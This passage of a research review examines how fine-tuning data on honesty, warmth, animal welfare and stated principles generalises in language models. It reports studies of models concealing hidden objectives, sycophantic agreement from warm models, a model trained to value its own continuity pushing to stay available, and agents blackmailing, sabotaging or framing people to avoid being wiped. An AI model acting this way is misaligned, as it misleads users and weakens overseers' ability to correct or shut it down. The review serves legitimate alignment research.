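The numbers in the third row are the confession rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones, in percentage points. The original GPT-4.1 also scored about 5 under the strongest pressure, so on-policy training produced no measurable improvement in that condition. A test without pressure would not have shown this.

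It isn't clear why off-policy training transfers better. Detection of hidden objectives was nearly the same whether the researchers trained the model on mistakes it made rarely or on those it made often. This counts against the explanation that the model treats its own mistakes as correct, so that admitting them is no different from saying something false. Both models rejected wrong answers from elsewhere 89% of the time, so the on-policy model had not merely learned to disown its own answers. It also rejected its own wrong answers more often than the off-policy model did (47% against 27%).

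Weaker obedience could also explain the difference between the two models. Their results differ sharply only when a system prompt tells them to conceal something, and Li and colleagues found that training on false answers makes a model less likely to follow system prompts. Measuring obedience in both models would help to show whether off-policy training produces more honesty. Chaurasia and colleagues used only GPT-4.1 and mostly a single random seed, so the result also needs repeating.

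This result does not necessarily conflict with the success of Qwen-written honesty data, because the experiments changed different things. For the Goals mix, Casademunt and colleagues replaced the admissions, whereas Chaurasia and colleagues replaced the mistakes being admitted.

### Detecting lies instead of telling the truth

A developer could also train a model to recognise lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from open models in 12 settings designed to make them lie. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and give a one-letter verdict on whether it contained a lie. The training set covered half the types of lie, and the researchers tested the detectors on both halves.

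They measured the results with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. For types of lie in the training set, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. For other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets didn't improve generalisation.

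The limited transfer mostly followed surface similarity. A detector trained on models falsely claiming they could not do a task with ASCII characters also identified models that deliberately played bad chess moves. Training on factual lies did not improve detection in role-play.

Hopkins and colleagues offer several possible reasons. In one setting, a star next to an option influenced the model's choice, but the model gave other reasons for it. If the model has no access to the real cause, training can't teach it to report that cause. Some supposed lies may also be automatic reactions to a cue, and playing a role may temporarily change what a model believes. The labels were also uncertain, because a second check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them.

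Giving honest answers seems to generalise better than detecting lies, but no study here compares the two directly. The experiments used different models and different measures (honesty rates and AUROC). The one-letter format may also matter, as it did for some behaviours in Panickssery and colleagues' experiments.

The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the effect of honesty training also depends on how similar the training is to the test task. In Anthropic's study, training on the Goals mix alone worked best for producing honest answers, while training on the Follow-up mix alone worked best for improving lie detection, which resembles judging one's own earlier statement. Without fine-tuning, the models had an average AUROC of 0.82 when classifying their own statements. Honesty fine-tuning combined with a prompt raised this to 0.88, and steering lowered it to 0.54. Casademunt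 and colleagues found that honesty training slightly improved detection in their smaller Qwen model but not in the larger one.

For detection alone, a larger model may be more useful than fine-tuning. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3 235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompting. Most models also did better when asked whether another AI had lied, perhaps because a model playing a role tends to stay in it when asked about itself.

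## Training on caring answers

"Caring" can mean at least three things in a target field, and training on one need not produce the others. The wording can be warm, as in "I'm sorry you have to deal with this" in the landlord record. The content can show concern for the user's interests, as in the advice to find out whether the notice is valid before packing. An answer can also show moral concern for people or animals outside the conversation. If the landlord were the user and asked how to get a tenant out within two weeks, such an answer would consider what happens to the tenant.

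These behaviours can conflict. Suppose the tenant is wrongly convinced the notice is valid. Agreeing might sound friendlier, but someone who cared about the tenant's interests would point out the mistake. If no record in the bank contains such a conflict, the training data don't show how the model should resolve one.

### Warm answers and factual errors

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the largest test of a warm tone, published in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions. In the training data, this meant more expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns such as "we", informal wording and validating language.

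The researchers started with a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated. They removed unsuitable content and sorted the rest into refusals, factual questions, creative tasks, technical questions, requests for advice and everything else. They sampled equally from these six groups to get 1,617 conversations with 3,667 model answers. They included refusals so the training would not teach the models to stop refusing harmful requests.

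GPT-4o then rewrote every answer in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve its exact meaning and factual accuracy. To check this, the researchers compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, a sample of that size can't rule out changed content in up to about 6% of the answers, or more than 200 of them. Some target answers may therefore have softened corrections that the originals made plainly.

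The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They measured warmth by using GPT-2, an older model, to compute how much more probable an answer was after words like "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the outputs warmer than those of the original models.

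The main tests used questions with verifiable answers: 500 on trivia, 500 that invite common misconceptions, 500 on medicine and 125 on disinformation such as conspiracy theories. The medical questions came from exams, and the researchers reworded them so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were correct.

The original models got 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjustment for differences between models and tests. The increases of 10 to 30 points reported in the study's abstract can only describe the worse-affected models and conditions.

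In some errors, the warm model failed to commit to a well-established fact. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes a user who asked whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic. The original model answered yes and called the evidence overwhelming, while the warm model acknowledged "lots of differing opinions". When another user said they believed Hitler had escaped to Argentina, the warm model replied that many people believe this and that declassified documents support the idea.

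Ibrahim and colleagues tested when warmth did the most harm by adding a sentence to the user's prompt about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or the importance of the answer. In half the conditions, they also added a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe.

| Addition to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
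| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Importance of the answer | 7.4 |
| Any relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness had the largest effect of any single feeling or relationship, while anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. The warm models made 11 points more errors when the user stated a wrong belief and about 7 points more when the user stated no belief, so roughly 4 points reflect sycophancy, a greater tendency to agree with the user. That tendency would probably spread to other subjects, because sycophancy spread readily between subjects in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments.

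### What the controls rule out

A general loss of knowledge or safety training from fine-tuning is an unlikely explanation, at least in the four larger models. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. But choosing the right letter on MMLU is a different task from telling a sad user that a belief is false, and Panickssery and colleagues' results show that a model's behaviour can differ between multiple-choice and open-ended answers.

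Answer length can't explain much of the effect of warmth either. Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877 for the original ones, and each additional 100 characters was associated with 0.32 points fewer errors. But adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

In the most informative control, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o were trained on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. This matches the design of a paired bank, with warm answers in one field and cold answers in the other. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' rates to 13 points below them. They were consistently lower than the warm models' rates, and the difference was significant in 79% of conditions. The questions and fine-tuning therefore don't seem to reduce accuracy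 by themselves. The comparison is less exact for GPT-4o, because its cold version needed a lower learning rate to keep training stable.

The cold answers may differ from the warm ones in more than warmth, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, a concise answer might state a fact more plainly. Their earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), included cold versions of only two models and concluded that the loss of reliability came specifically from warmth. The *Nature* version says changes related to warmth "probably" drive the loss, and its title says warmth training "can" reduce accuracy.

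*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) criticises the study for lacking a neutral control. It argues that the decline may come from training on unfamiliar conversations, and that separating this from the effect of tone requires a model trained on the same data with no particular tone. Its own experiments include such a control and also examine warmth from prompting and from reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy. It argues that developers should ask when warmth suits a task rather than whether models should be warm at all.

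A cold control may not be enough to isolate the effect of warmth. Suppose, for example, that training on these conversations adds 5 points to the error rate, a warm style adds 2 more, and a cold style removes 5. The warm model would then be 7 points worse than the original and the cold model no worse, much as Ibrahim and colleagues found, but most of the warm model's extra errors would come from the conversations. A neutral model would be 5 points worse than the original in this example, but about as accurate as the original if warmth were the whole cause. However, the cold style would have to cancel the effect of the conversations almost exactly in both Qwen and GPT-4o, which seems less likely than an effect of warmth.

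Ibrahim and colleagues also gave three original models the warmth instructions in a system prompt. Accuracy again fell, by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B when users stated wrong beliefs. The effects were generally smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. Since a prompt doesn't change the weights, damage from fine-tuning can't be the only reason warmer models make more errors.

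The researchers offer two explanations for the link. In the human conversations that models learn from, people often soften or withhold the truth to be kind. Human raters who help train chat models may also reward warmth over correctness. The experiments don't directly support either explanation. A third possible explanation is how warmth was defined in the training data, because a model that learns to validate feelings might also validate the beliefs that come with them.

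Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on warm answers that disagree with the user, such as those a skilled therapist might give, but leave open whether this would preserve both warmth and accuracy. Applying the suggestion to a question bank would mean adding records where the user is wrong and the caring answer gently says so.

### Concern for animals

The animal-welfare experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy trained for moral concern instead of tone. GPT-5.5 wrote 500 everyday questions with an animal angle, 50 in each of ten categories such as food, clothing, pest control and wildlife. GPT-4.1 wrote five answers to each question and then produced two further versions of every answer, giving three matched training sets of 2,500 examples. One question asks whether there is any good reason to kill a harmless spider instead of moving it outdoors:

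| Answer type | How GPT-4.1 produced it | Reasons it gave for moving the spider |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Answered the question from a short statement of principles | The spider probably has some form of sentience, and it eats insects |
| Rewrite | Revised the one-shot answer to make its moral reasons more explicit and specific | The spider may have experiences that matter morally, so harming it needs a strong reason, and it eats pests |
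| Stripped | Kept the rewrite's recommendation but replaced its moral reasons with practical ones | The spider eats pests, and moving it avoids a mess |

According to the principles, moral consideration should depend on the capacity to suffer, not on species, though human interests still count. The principles also call for some caution when it is uncertain whether an animal is sentient.

De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3.5-4B on each set separately, with three random seeds, and tested the resulting models on 200 held-out prompts. There were 30 prompts each for home advice, practical advice, role-play, creative writing, coding and factual questions, plus 20 adversarial prompts, in which the user might claim that shrimp don't feel pain or ask for a fast way to kill crabs. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 5 for concern about animal welfare.

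Models trained on one-shot or rewritten answers scored higher than both the original model and the one trained on stripped answers. In a separate comparison, training on GPT-4.1's rewrites gave an average score of 2.03, and training on a larger Qwen model's rewrites gave 1.65. These averages are low partly because they include prompts where animals are irrelevant. If all 60 coding and factual prompts scored zero, an overall average of 2.03 would mean an average of 2.9 on the other 140.

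GPT-4.1 wrote the training answers and also judged the results, so it may have favoured its own style. This bias can't easily explain the gap between rewritten and stripped answers, because GPT-4.1 wrote both. A more serious limitation is that the score measures expressed concern. A model trained on stripped answers learns to recommend moving the spider without mentioning its suffering, so it would get a low score even if it recommended sparing animals just as often. Scoring the recommendations separately would show whether the moral reasons changed what the model advised or only how it justified the advice.

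On coding and factual science questions, the trained model gave normal answers without bringing up animals, as in the earlier software-testing example. This suggests that the behaviour stayed where it was relevant, but the evidence comes from only 60 prompts. Even if animals never came up in 60 independent answers, the true rate of such mentions could be almost 5%.

The training also lowered scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The original model scored about 73%, while models trained on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 57% and 60%, a range that includes models from the self-preservation experiment. When the model being trained wrote the animal-welfare rewrites itself, it scored 67%. The effects on the model's abilities therefore spread further beyond the training examples than the subject of the answers did.

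### From animals to people

Concern for animals might also make a model more compassionate towards people. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found some evidence of this, but they used a different method from training on a target field. They trained on documents such as policy memos, research abstracts and news articles, rather than on answers to questions, and applied the loss to all of the text.

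Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the documents from a template whose central claim was that empathy for animals and other non-human beings emerges by itself when developers train an AI system for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,700 of these documents. As a control, they trained the same model on documents about urban density, produced the same way. They chose this topic because, like animal welfare, it is associated with the political left, so political slant alone should not produce a difference between the two trained models.

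The model trained on animal documents showed more compassion towards humans than the control (p = 0.007), and still did after both had further training on ordinary instructions (p = 0.009). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of training had the same effect. The researchers also built ANIMA, a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare. After further training on 5,000 unrelated question-and-answer pairs, the animal-trained model scored 55.7% and the control 44.8%.

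The result for humans is weaker than it looks from the p-values. The benchmark has only five questions on human compassion, and they mix different kinds of caring. In one, a user wants a homeless person to stop asking for money outside the office, and a good answer shows concern for the homeless person, who is not part of the conversation. In another, a user thinks their daughter's transgender identity is a phase. The animal-trained model's published answer opens with sympathy for a "tough and emotional time", which is partly a matter of tone. Both models also often lapsed into gibberish or other languages, so differences in their ability to answer questions at all may have affected the scores. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

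The documents might also have affected answers about people directly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh say that humans are absent from the training data. They presumably mean human welfare, since the published examples name human researchers. But the template links good AI assistants with "welfare considerations" in general, and a model could extend that link to people without first learning to care about animals.

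The training may also have had drawbacks. The animal-trained model did worse than the control at giving practical recommendations (p = 0.005), and it seemed to defer less to users on some questions. But it scored almost the same as the original model on a standard benchmark for corrigibility.

Another part of the study did train on answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared the documents with about the same number of compassionate answers to questions about animals, using ANIMA scores:

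| Stage | Trained on answers | Trained on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before any ordinary instruction training | 40.4% | 76.8% |
| After 2,500 ordinary examples | 41.7% | 47.9% |
| After 5,000 ordinary examples | 51.7% | 52.2% |

Documents had a large initial advantage, but it almost disappeared with further training. The comparison can't show that documents are the better format, because they provided 5.12 million tokens of relevant training text and the answers only 0.19 million. Another weakness is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and scored the test. Documents from Gemini produced higher scores than those from Grok or Claude models, which could mean that the scoring was biased towards Gemini's own style.

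Brazilek and Tidmarsh left human compassion out of this comparison because the test questions closely resembled the format of the training answers. Their evidence of transfer from animals to people therefore comes only from documents. A paired bank of answers about animals might produce the same transfer, but they did not test this.

### Why warmth changed accuracy and animal concern stayed in place

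The results of the warmth and animal-welfare experiments differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether their models' factual answers were correct. De la Fuente and Conmy checked whether their models' factual answers expressed concern for animals, so a wrong answer that didn't mention animals would have counted as normal. The contrast is reversed on tests of general ability, where most of the warm models kept their MMLU scores but the animal-welfare models lost accuracy on GPQA.

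The range of the training questions probably also matters. Ibrahim and colleagues' training answers were warm whether the user wanted a poem, a fact or some code, so nothing in the data tied the tone to certain requests. The animal-welfare questions all involved animals, which was a clear cue for when the behaviour applied. But a narrow range of questions isn't enough to contain a behaviour, since training on unsafe medical advice led to unsafe advice on other subjects. Researchers could test this explanation by training a model to be warm only towards distressed users and measuring its accuracy on plain trivia questions.

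Another explanation is that warmth conflicts with accuracy more often than concern for animals does. Telling users that they are wrong can seem unfriendly, whereas concern for animals is irrelevant to most coding or science questions. When a user claimed that shrimp feel no pain, the animal-welfare training favoured disagreement. Concern for animals might conflict with accuracy when the evidence for sentience is weak, as in the question of whether oysters suffer. A model trained to show concern might overstate that evidence, and a test of concern alone would count the overstatement as success.

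The source of the answers and the amount of training also differed. GPT-4o wrote the warm answers, so four of the five students were trained on another model's writing. But GPT-4o also became less accurate, so this probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The animal-welfare models had more passes through their data and a learning rate ten times higher than the open warm models, which might have contributed to their lower GPQA scores. Heavier training can't explain why the more lightly trained warm models made more factual errors.

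None of these experiments isolated the effect of concern for the user's interests. A direct test would train copies of one model on different versions of the same answers: neutral, warm in tone only, and warm while correcting the user's mistakes. If the copy trained on the last version stayed accurate with sad or mistaken users, the problem would be what the warm answers taught the model to do about mistakes, not their tone.

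## Training on answers that give reasons or follow principles

When a set of caring answers is consistent with several rules, a developer can state the intended rule, or the reason for it, in the answers. The landlord answer could explain that frightened people make better decisions once they understand their situation. That reason applies equally to an eviction, a failed exam or a diagnosis, so it supports the same behaviour in all three cases. But the evidence is mixed on whether including such explanations in the training answers makes a behaviour spread further.

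### A stated rule and a neutral sentence

De la Fuente and Conmy tested the idea in its simplest form in their boxing experiment. GPT-4.1 wrote 150 elementary word problems with worked solutions that ended in a boxed answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on these solutions and, in separate runs, on the same solutions with one fixed sentence in front. They then tested each version on seven kinds of question outside mathematics, such as requests for gift ideas and technical help.

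| Sentence in front of each training answer | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| Various neutral sentences | 21.5–24.7% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems" | 62.5% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same statement, with no loss on the boxed answer | 97.4% |

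For the last row, the researchers left the boxed answers out of the loss, so training never directly made a box more probable. The models still boxed at least as often. They had presumably learned to write the sentence, and then continued in line with it. Placing the sentence at the start of an answer at test time also makes a model box more, which supports this explanation. The experiment therefore largely tests how one sentence transfers. That sentence is identical in all 150 examples and doesn't mention mathematics, so it should transfer to gift questions unusually easily.

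The rule doesn't have to come first in the training answers. In runs on the newer Qwen3.5-4B, a paraphrase of it appeared anywhere in the first five sentences, and the models boxed 95.6% of answers outside mathematics.

De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for the 62.5%, but they suggest that the sentence about a "set of problems" may encourage the model to treat a request as an exercise with a formatted answer. Another possibility is that any fixed opening makes an answer about gifts begin like a training answer, and the model continues in the same way. This would explain why every neutral sentence helped, but not why some helped so much more than others. Without these controls, the whole increase from 10.3% to 94.5% would have looked like the effect of stating the rule, which added only 32 percentage points over the most effective neutral sentence.

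Stating a rule in the training answers also has a drawback, because the model repeats the rule. A developer who used this method to teach care would get a model that keeps saying it cares, and the judge was supposed to remove answers like that from the training file.

The self-preservation experiment in the same study used fuller reasons and, like the animal-welfare experiment, had one-shot, rewritten and stripped answers. GPT-4.1 answered 454 questions using a set of principles that made the model's continued operation a central value but left the final say to humans. In one rewritten answer, the assistant is asked whether it wants to keep answering questions, and says that it does and that it strongly values continuity. In the stripped version, it calls the ability to keep answering "useful" and recommends options that preserve shared context, but expresses no wish of its own.

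The researchers tested the trained models in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. In each, another model talked to the trained model for up to eight turns, and a judge scored the conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. Models trained on the rewritten answers scored highest. One of them, acting as a university help desk, kept recommending that it stay available during an account migration, although the user had repeatedly asked for a short incident note instead of a pitch. The behaviour carried over to these longer conversations even though every training example was a single answer.

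This is weaker evidence about reasons than it seems. The stripped answers still argue for keeping the system running, so the experiment compares different kinds of reasons rather than testing reasons against no reasons. A different model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote the stripped answers and later judged the conversations. The score counts self-preserving reasoning as well as actions, so a model that has learned to talk about its own stake can score higher without resisting shutdown any more than before. The animal-welfare experiment has a similar problem, because its judge scored expressed concern.

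### Reasons for refusing and advice to users

Anthropic's research for *Teaching Claude Why* measured actions. In its tests, Claude works as an agent with a goal and finds an unethical way to protect that goal or itself. It might learn, for example, that an engineer is about to wipe it and that the same engineer is having an affair, which makes blackmail possible. The other two tests involve sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues averaged the rates of misaligned action over the three tests and compared versions of Claude Sonnet 4 with different training:

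| Training data | Approximate size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same dilemmas, with explicit reasoning about values | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row used about 10,000 conversations, all of which a judge had confirmed showed the assistant behaving well. For the third row, the researchers sampled new answers with an extra instruction, then removed it before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. Repeating some of these comparisons with exactly 8,000 conversations in each set gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't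 explain the difference.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their two published examples show that the added instruction changed more than the reasons. The examples come from different dilemmas. Without the instruction, the assistant mostly weighs the safety of ships against speed before it refuses to sabotage a rival system. With the instruction, it goes through its ethical obligations, refuses to alter performance data, and plans to document the situation and raise it through proper channels. A model trained on the second kind of answer gets an example of what to do instead of misbehaving.

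The results may also depend on how likely the model was to give the answers before training. The answers behind the 15% result were ordinary samples that a judge had filtered. If Claude Sonnet 4 wrote them, they were already fairly likely, so training on them would have changed the model little. Answers written under an extra instruction would be less likely without it, so training on them would change the model more. Training on answers sampled with an instruction that changed only their style would help to show how much of the improvement came from using less likely answers.

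The more surprising result is that the advice set matched a set 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests. To build the advice set, the researchers divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and conduct it wants from the model, into sections. Claude generated relevant scenarios for each section, drafted the user's messages and revised them to sound more natural. It then answered them under an added instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, a new instance of Claude reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

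When the researchers skipped the revision of the user's messages, the rate of misaligned actions was 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full procedure. When they skipped the final rewrite of the answers, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. The unrevised answers came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so they probably already contained some ethical reasoning. The rewrite evidently added something essential, but the ablation can't show whether that was better reasons, better advice or a larger departure from Claude's usual answers.

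The advice data may also be closer to the tests than its format suggests. In one published example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to shut down more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold. It asks what caused an earlier automated outage and suggests keeping human approval for the most disruptive measures. The subject is far from blackmail, but both cases involve deciding whether an urgent goal justifies getting around human control. The researchers designed the whole set around users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or avoiding oversight.

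After this training, the model reasoned differently in the blackmail test as well. In a published excerpt, it lists five options, rejects blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and decides to accept the wipe. As in the boxing experiment, the model may be writing a reason and then acting consistently with it. The excerpt can't establish this, because a model that has become less inclined to blackmail might also write better reasons for declining.

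Anthropic's released models offer some further evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas resembling the tests and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Reasons and the choice between rules

Reasons most clearly affect which rule a model learns from ambiguous answers. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave the reasons in separate documents. A model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave, and midtraining here means training on documents about the spec between pretraining and fine-tuning on answers.

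In their simplest experiment, the answers express preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. They then gave both copies the same fine-tuning on the cheese answers. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

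The two models were trained on identical answers, so the quality and variety of the answers can't explain why the models differed. The answers still contributed, because models trained on the same documents but given ordinary instruction training instead of the cheese answers showed the values less strongly. In the two-term example, the documents would help determine what the general tendency g consists of, and the answers would then strengthen it.

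Li and colleagues used the same method to try to reduce agentic misalignment, with a spec on self-preservation. The documents discussed how fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They fine-tuned the model on single-turn conversations but tested it in a company's email system. The table gives the rates of misaligned action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
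|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Answers with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then answers | 5% | 7% |

On both models, training on documents and then on answers without reasoning also did better than training only on answers with reasoning, so the reasons don't have to be in the target field. Li and colleagues report that the documents let them reach the same result with 10 to 60 times fewer answers, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents. The advantage can also disappear with enough data. Without any documents, Qwen3-32B trained on answers with reasoning reached a rate near zero as the number of answers rose towards 80,000.

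Anthropic's results also favour documents for teaching principles. In one experiment, documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. When Kutasov and colleagues converted documents about the constitution into questions and answers, models remembered the content less well and made up more of it. On open questions about values, the two formats gave more similar results.

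In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) included the reasons in the answers. Their data resemble a question bank with four target fields. They collected replies to harmful requests from a version of Mistral 7B trained only to be helpful. A larger model then criticised and revised these replies under one of four constitutions. The consequentialist constitution is based on the outcomes of actions, the deontological one on duties and rights, and the virtue one on excellent character and judgement. The fourth, called "subordinate", requires the assistant to accept human authority over its goals.

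All four usually led to a refusal, but for different reasons. When a user asks how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the consequentialist answer warns of harm to the co-worker and the team. The deontological answer appeals to the co-worker's inviolable dignity, and the subordinate answer appeals to a stable and harmonious workplace. Each training set combined 500 such answers with 500 ordinary helpful ones. "Broad" sets covered many kinds of harm, while "narrow" sets covered only harassment or only illegal acts.

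The researchers then asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements, including one that certain duties hold regardless of the consequences. They ranked each model's agreement with its own theory among its four results and against the other models', then combined the two ranks into a score from 2 to 8. Random rankings would average 5.

| Constitution | Broad training | Narrow training |
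|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

Three of the four constitutions shaped the models' stated views well beyond the subject of the training answers, even when those answers covered only one kind of harm. The virtue result is the least informative of the three because the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics. The subordinate models did no better than chance on this measure, partly because the broad model hedged so much.

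The test covers what models say about ethics, which may not match what they do. Some of the transfer may also be only in vocabulary. The deontological training answers use phrases about inviolable dignity and treating people merely as means, and the narrow deontological model used very similar phrases when it explained why it agreed with a statement about duty. Asking the models to decide cases where the theories conflict would better test whether they had learned the principles.

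### Good behaviour from one subject to others

Del Pinal and colleagues also measured whether the refusals spread. On a general test of harmful requests, the original model gave unsafe responses more than 90% of the time. Every narrow model lowered that rate, the least effective by about 56 percentage points. The researchers call this emergent alignment, by analogy with emergent misalignment.

They took some care to keep the test topics out of the training data. They tested the harassment models on requests about chemical and biological weapons, after two judge models checked 700 candidate training prompts and found two to remove. They used requests for misinformation to test the models trained on illegal acts, and found no overlap to remove.

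The safety ranking of the constitutions depended on the training set. With broad training, the virtue model was the safest overall, the consequentialist and deontological models were about equal, and the subordinate model was the least safe. After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model was the safest. On misinformation, the virtue, consequentialist and deontological models were about equal with broad training, but the consequentialist model did worse than the other two after training only on illegal acts. A developer who picks principles by their results on familiar subjects could therefore pick ones that spread less well. However, the study trained only one model for each combination of constitution and data, so differences between training runs might account for some of these changes in rank.

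The study is good evidence that refusals spread, but it can't show that the principles made them spread further, because none of the models trained on plain refusals without reasons. Learning to refuse harassment requests might lead a model to refuse requests about weapons whatever reasons it gives. A model that refused everything would also get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests, though the helpful half of the training data presumably discouraged blanket refusal.

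In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found similar transfer without using target answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The grader used criteria written for each conversation, based on 15 traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. These conversations made up 5% of the training data. The researchers trained a comparison model on the standard data alone, using the same amount of computing power.

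The trained model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. In a stricter experiment, the added conversations were only about health. That model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests and significantly worse on one. On coding tasks designed to elicit cheating, the score for honest behaviour rose from 0.14 to 0.40. In the reverse experiment, a model whose added data excluded health and science improved on health tests.

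Jagadeesh and colleagues also kept the conversations but replaced the reward for beneficial traits with one for general helpfulness and following instructions. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten tests, whereas the original reward had improved results on seven. The improvement therefore required the model to learn a particular way of responding to the added questions, not just to train on them.

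Some of the improvement came with more caution. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. In cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

Bad behaviour also seemed to spread less in the trained model. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had no reinforcement learning. This comparison can't separate the effect of the beneficial traits from the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

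The OpenAI study shows that good behaviour can spread from one subject to others without written examples of the reasons for it. But the grader may have rewarded reasons, since one of the traits was explaining how the model reached its answer. The model also trained on its own outputs, so the result may not carry over to SFT on answers that another model wrote.

### Better reasons or better answers

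Answers that give reasons are often longer than other answers, have usually been revised more, and may cover a wider range of situations. Any of these differences could make a behaviour spread further, and Kutasov and colleagues themselves stress the quality and variety of training data.

Varied training data can help even when the answers give no reasons. In a reinforcement-learning experiment, Kutasov and colleagues left the users' messages unchanged but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model never needed. The model improved faster on the tests of unethical action. Variety could also explain some of the advice set's success. The advice set covered a wide range of problems, whereas the dilemmas built to resemble the tests shared a structure, so many of them may have taught the same lesson.

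Li and colleagues made the best comparison between reasons and additional detail. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third had many more specific rules and was as long as the one with explanations. The researchers used the same amount of training data for each. Both longer specs reduced misaligned actions compared with the bare rules, so detailed instructions also improved generalisation. Explanations did have an advantage on one kind of failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm:

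| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| More specific rules | 12% | 2% |
| Explanations of the rules | 2% | 0% |

The results of the boxing and cheese experiments are harder to explain by quality or variety, because the researchers kept the worked solutions or the cheese answers the same. They show that a stated rule or reason can determine what a model generalises, which is useful to anyone with an ambiguous question bank. But the behaviours involved are very simple, and the experiments are much weaker evidence that adding reasons to an already detailed caring answer would make care spread further.

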